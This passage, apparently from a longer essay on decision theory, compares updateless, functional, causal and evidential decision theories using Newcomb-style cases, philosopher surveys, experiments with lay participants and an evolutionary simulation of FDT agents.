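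A fully updateless agent faces a different difficulty. He acts on the policy he would have chosen earlier, so he needs to know which earlier point of view counts. He can't use his childhood point of view, because he was ignorant then and may have held beliefs he now rejects. Often he never knew about the offer without also knowing the result. Suppose Omega bases the mugging on whether some remote digit of pi is odd instead of on a coin. The policy of paying is attractive only to someone who doesn't know the digit, so an agent who has calculated it must reason as though he had forgotten that calculation but remembered everything else. Nobody has a rule for deciding what to forget. A ban on actions that are certain to lose value would at least exclude many foolish policies, but updateless agents have given up that ban.

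The remaining dispute may also be about little more than the word "rational", but settling how to use that word won't tell an agent what to do. Everyone agrees that it is better to be someone who pays the driver, that anyone who can commit to paying should do so, and that paying in town brings no further benefit. The agent in town must still decide whether to pay, and such choices can matter enormously. Suppose someone has a button that would destroy the world, and aliens will invade only if they predict she won't press it in response. She would rather live under the aliens than die. A policy of pressing would probably have kept them away, but they have arrived, and she must decide whether to press the button. People who threaten one another with nuclear weapons face a similar choice.

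### What a verdict on a case can show

Both sides appeal to verdicts on cases when it suits them. Gibbard and Harper treat the absurdity of leaving a visible $1,000 as evidence against the argument from riches. Many people also find it obvious that one should take only the closed box in the original problem, but Gibbard and Harper treat that reaction as something to explain away. Yudkowsky admits that his own manuscript argues from cases. He uses the gum case against EDT, and he raises the stakes in Newcomb's problem by supposing that a black hole is approaching the Earth. The open box holds a device with a 5% chance of deflecting it, and the closed box either is empty or holds a device with a 99% chance. He asks what readers would want the person choosing on their behalf to do, and suggests that people who change their answer are now attending to the stakes instead of their ideas about rationality.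 That may be so, but a defender of Guaranteed Payoffs could say the same about anyone who stops favoring FDT when the loss changes from $1,000 to burning alive.

People can also reach a theory's verdict by reasoning that is incompatible with the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who gets a letter from an honest and accurate predictor. He writes that he has sent it because either her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000, or she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, but not both. An EDT agent pays, because paying is a sign that there are no termites. Most people think this is silly, and FDT also recommends refusing. But the natural reason to refuse is that the house either has termites already or doesn't, and two-boxers reason the same way about the closed box. FDT's reason is that agents who refuse receive fewer letters and are no more likely to have termites.

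The intuition about Bomb may be unreliable, because nobody has a feel for a chance of one in 10²⁴. If the predictor erred once in a hundred, FDT would recommend Left only to someone who valued his life at less than $10,000. It recommends certain death only where the agent's policy made that outcome extraordinarily unlikely. But the tiny probability can't fully explain the intuition, because many people also think it foolish to take a visible million and leave the $1,000 beside it, even though the numbers there are easy to grasp. In both cases the agent knows the facts, but FDT requires him to choose as if he didn't.

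That is good evidence that people's ordinary idea of a reason for acting is tied to the situation they know they are in. It doesn't prove that the idea is correct, as Schwarz admits when he says that neither side can establish its verdict on blackmail from neutral premises. But the verdict does make it harder to defend the claim that FDT ranks the acts open to an agent now. In the original Newcomb's problem, that claim is at least compatible with everything the agent knows. When the agent can see the bomb, the only argument for taking Left is that agents who would take it hardly ever have to.

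## Surveys, experiments and simulated populations

Philosophers who argue from verdicts on cases usually rely on their own and their colleagues' verdicts. Surveys and experiments can show how common each verdict is, and simulations can show which kinds of agent multiply when payoffs determine who reproduces. Inferring which act is right from any of these results requires a further premise, which differs with the kind of data.

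### What philosophers answer

PhilPapers, an online philosophy index, surveyed philosophers in November 2009. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2013) reports the results, with a main sample of 931 philosophers from 99 departments. A second survey in late 2020 invited 7,685 philosophers from a wider range of countries, and 1,785 completed it. PhilPeople's *Survey questions* lists the full wording as "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" Respondents could accept an answer or lean toward it, and the table counts both. Its 2020 figures come from *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*.

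| Group | Respondents | One box | Two boxes | Two-boxers among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, 99 departments | 931 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 60% |
| 2020, comparable departments | 470 | 28% | 43% | 61% |
| 2020, all departments | 1,071 | 31% | 39% | 56% |
| 2020, decision theorists | 48 | 21% | 73% | 78% |

The last column gives the fairest comparison because the 2009 percentages include people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem, while the 2020 percentages exclude them. Opinion in similar departments hardly changed in eleven years.

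Decision theorists favor two-boxing much more strongly than other philosophers do. Their training may have shown them that the case for two-boxing is better, or may only have taught them to think in causal terms. People already drawn to CDT may also have been more likely to enter the field. Among 217 philosophy undergraduates in the 2009 data, 40 favored one box and 35 favored two, which fits all of these explanations. A survey that followed the same students through their training could distinguish between the explanations.

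The surveys record what philosophers think is right, so they bear on the dispute more directly than a record of what people do. But someone who answers "one box" may accept EDT, TDT or McClennen's resolute choice, and the answer doesn't distinguish between them. Treating the two-boxers' majority as evidence for CDT also requires a reason to think that specialists judge this question well. Specialists know the arguments better than most people, but a reader who has already weighed those arguments learns little more from how many specialists found them convincing.

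### What other people choose

Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected all the polls they could find on Newcomb's problem. According to *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, a LessWrong post about their review, groups other than professional philosophers tend to prefer taking one box.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes three earlier studies and adds two experiments. The results vary widely:

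| Study | People | Took one box |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who wrote to Martin Gardner, 1974 | 652 | 74% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson, 1979 | 19 | 89% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% |
| *Implicit Decision Theory*, experiment 1 | 99 | 85% |
| *Implicit Decision Theory*, experiment 2 | 92 | 34% |

Gardner's readers chose whether to write in, and they had just read an argument for each side. MacCrimmon and Larsson ran a controlled study, but their participants may have thought that their choice could somehow affect the earlier prediction. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to prevent this by making the predictor a fictitious computer program that relied on an existing database. Most of their participants still took one box.

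Shafir and Tversky also had students play one-off prisoner's dilemmas, and in some rounds they told a player what the other had already chosen. Players cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other had defected, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know. Someone who reasons by dominance would defect in all three situations. Shafir and Tversky attributed such choices to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something already settled, though they don't believe they can.

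This may be how people think, but calling it magical assumes the causal view. Shafir and Tversky held that without backwards causation, nobody has grounds for taking one box, which is the claim in dispute. An EDT agent who thought that her opponent reasoned much as she did could show the same pattern in the prisoner's dilemma. She could cooperate while her choice was evidence about her opponent's, then defect once she learned what the opponent had chosen, because her choice was no longer evidence about it. A TDT agent who updated on what she had heard could behave the same way.

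In the two newer experiments, a game show host offers the contestant $1,000, which she can take or refuse. A machine that has made two million predictions without error has already paid $1,000,000 into her bank account if it predicted that she would refuse. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people refused the $1,000. In the second, 31 of 92 did.

Unlike the first version, the second explained that the machine collects information about contestants before the show, asked four comprehension questions instead of two, and recruited people through a different website. The paper gives most weight to the change in questions. The original two covered only cases in which the machine was right, while the new ones also asked what a contestant would receive if it was wrong. The paper suggests that people tend to treat a very strong correlation as a causal connection, and that thinking about the machine's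 mistakes stops them from doing so.

That explanation is plausible, but an experiment that changes three things at once can't show which of them mattered. Both experiments also excluded about 71% of participants, mostly for failing attention and comprehension checks. If people who find it hard to imagine a mistaken machine are also more likely to refuse the money, the harder questions would have removed some one-boxers.

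There may be no neutral way to ask people about Newcomb's problem. Someone who considers only correct predictions compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, as a TDT agent does, while someone who considers all four outcomes sees the table that causal theorists use to argue that two-boxing dominates. The experiments show that people's answers depend heavily on which comparison they have just been thinking about. This weakens any argument that either one-boxing or two-boxing must be right because it is the natural response.

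The choices are also weaker evidence of people's principles than they seem. The philosopher Dilip Ninan has pointed out that a follower of CDT should take one box if she thinks there is a small chance that her choice affects the contents. With the usual amounts, any chance above one in a thousand is enough. Many participants who one-boxed may therefore have been reasoning causally about a machine they didn't fully understand.

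The two-boxers in these experiments don't look much like causal theorists either. The researchers asked people to imagine waking up after a night out, unable to remember what they had chosen, and to say which choice they would prefer to discover. Joyce's Rachel would hope to find that she had refused the $1,000, because then she would almost certainly be rich. In the second experiment, 56 of 61 two-boxers preferred to find that they had taken the money. They chose as CDT recommends, but apparently without drawing the distinction between good news and good choices that Joyce uses to defend two-boxing.

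Neither experiment varied the machine's accuracy or the prizes. If the smaller prize were $500,000, the accuracy above which EDT recommends taking one box would rise from 50.05% to 75%. TDT's threshold would rise with it if the prediction depended on the agent's reasoning. People who switched near these thresholds would be treating the prediction as linked to their choice, but the switch wouldn't show whether they reasoned like EDT or TDT agents.

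### Four friends and two problems

Yudkowsky tried to separate those two ways of reasoning by presenting Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Soda, his ice-cream case, to four friends who had never heard of either. He used the same amounts and the same 90% probability in each problem. EDT recommends one box and chocolate, CDT recommends two boxes and vanilla, and TDT recommends one box and vanilla.

One friend took both boxes and ate vanilla. The other three took one box. Two of these chose vanilla immediately, and the third said chocolate, then reconsidered and chose vanilla. Two of the one-boxers thought their answers were consistent. The other one-boxer felt some inconsistency but kept both answers.

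The test bears on an explanation that Nozick proposed in 1993, that people weigh causal and evidential expected utility together. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is better by $799,000 on the evidential calculation and worse by $1,000 on the causal one. Someone who gives the evidential side a weight of w, and the causal side 1 − w, takes one box if 799,000w > 1,000(1 − w), or w > 0.00125. The differences between chocolate and vanilla are the same, so anyone with a fixed weight high enough for one-boxing should also eat chocolate.

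Yudkowsky's sample of four people shows that some people one-box and also choose vanilla, so a one-boxer need not be an evidential reasoner. It can't show how common this combination is. Even if only half of all one-boxers would choose vanilla, three one-boxers picked at random would all choose it one time in eight. Yudkowsky admits that the sample is small. He also knew the people and questioned them himself, and one changed his answer during the conversation.

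The answers also don't show that anyone followed TDT. A causal reasoner who suspects that her choice might affect the predictor, but is sure that it can't affect which soda she drank, will also take one box and eat vanilla. Yudkowsky notes that his friends chose what they would have committed to beforehand, and he suggests that untrained people may be more coherent than theorists assume. It would be worth testing this on a few hundred strangers, varying the order of the problems and asking whether they think their choice could affect the prediction. Even if the hypothesis held up, it would only describe how people reason, and a defender of TDT would still need to explain why such coherence makes the choices right.

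### A simulated population

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tests FDT in a computer simulation. The main game is a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs to the player on the left:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 7 | 1 |
| Defect | 10 | 4 |

The population has 10,000 agents, divided equally among cooperators, defectors and FDT agents. Cooperators always cooperate and defectors always defect. Defectors represent CDT agents, because CDT recommends defecting in this game. FDT agents calculate what to do. Before playing, each agent receives a signal about its opponent's type, which is correct 90% of the time.

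In each generation, the program pairs agents at random 100 times. It then copies 1% of them, with a bias toward those with high total payoffs, and removes 1%, with a bias toward those with low totals. It also gives 0.1% of the agents a new type at random, so a type that has died out can return.

With these payoffs, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 3 and raises the other player's by 6. If an FDT agent supposes that its function returns "cooperate" on an FDT signal, it loses 3 for certain, but it gains 6 if the opponent is also an FDT agent and has received the same signal, because the two then act alike. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if the probability of such a match is above one half. This probability starts at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so FDT agents cooperate when the signal is "FDT" and defect otherwise. In the first generation they average 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1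 for CDT agents and 3.1 for Cooperators, and they go on to dominate the population.

The same calculation explains the results for weaker signals. If the signal's accuracy is p and the three types are equally common, the probability of a match is p², so p has to be above about 0.71. Once the Cooperators have gone and half of the remaining agents follow FDT, the threshold falls to about 0.64. In Topper's runs, FDT agents always defected when accuracy was 0.6 or lower, and they spread no faster than CDT agents, but they eventually took over when it was about 0.65. They also did well with randomly chosen payoffs, and they overcame a large initial CDT majority as long as random changes of type continued.

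This result depends on two assumptions. The program makes all FDT agents return the same output when they receive the same signal, so each is right to assume that their choices change together. It also prevents any other type from imitating their signal. Suppose a new type always defected but looked exactly like FDT agents. It would average 9.4 against them, while they average 6.7 among themselves, so it would spread. Once FDT agents made up less than about 56% of a population containing only them and these impostors, they would stop cooperating altogether. Topper's conclusion that CDT is open to invasion and FDT is not therefore holds only for the types in the simulation.

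Selection also wouldn't favor FDT over a much simpler program. If the FDT agents followed a fixed rule instead of calculating, cooperating on an FDT signal and defecting on any other, the payoffs in the main run would be the same. The simulation shows that agents do well when they can recognize their own kind and cooperate only with them, and FDT is one way to produce that behavior.

Another game depends even more on how Topper models CDT. Each agent picks a number from 0 to 100, and those closest to two-thirds of the average earn the most. A third of the agents pick at random. CDT agents ignore one another when they estimate the average, so they guess 23.68. FDT agents count everyone and guess 21.05, which is exactly two-thirds of the average. In repeated runs the population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. But agents can follow CDT and still predict what other CDT agents will guess.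 If they did, both types would guess 20, and neither would have an advantage. Topper acknowledges that this model of CDT is rather shallow.

The simulation of the transparent Newcomb problem bears most directly on which act is right. The prizes are 1,000 and 10,000, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. FDT agents leave the 1,000 and average 9,910, while CDT agents take it and average 1,100, so FDT spreads very quickly. Topper says that leaving the money may feel wrong but would rather settle the issue "empirically than by philosophical argument".

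The simulation can't show on its own that leaving the money is right. FDT agents multiply because they find both boxes full 99% of the time, while CDT agents do so 1% of the time. Causal theorists already grant that agents disposed to leave the money earn more. To conclude that leaving it is right, Topper needs something like Greene's premise linking a theory's success to the rationality of the acts it recommends. The program reproduces agents according to what their type tends to earn, which builds in TDT's standard of winning. FDT's spread therefore gives no independent reason to accept that standard, any more than the one-boxers' riches did.
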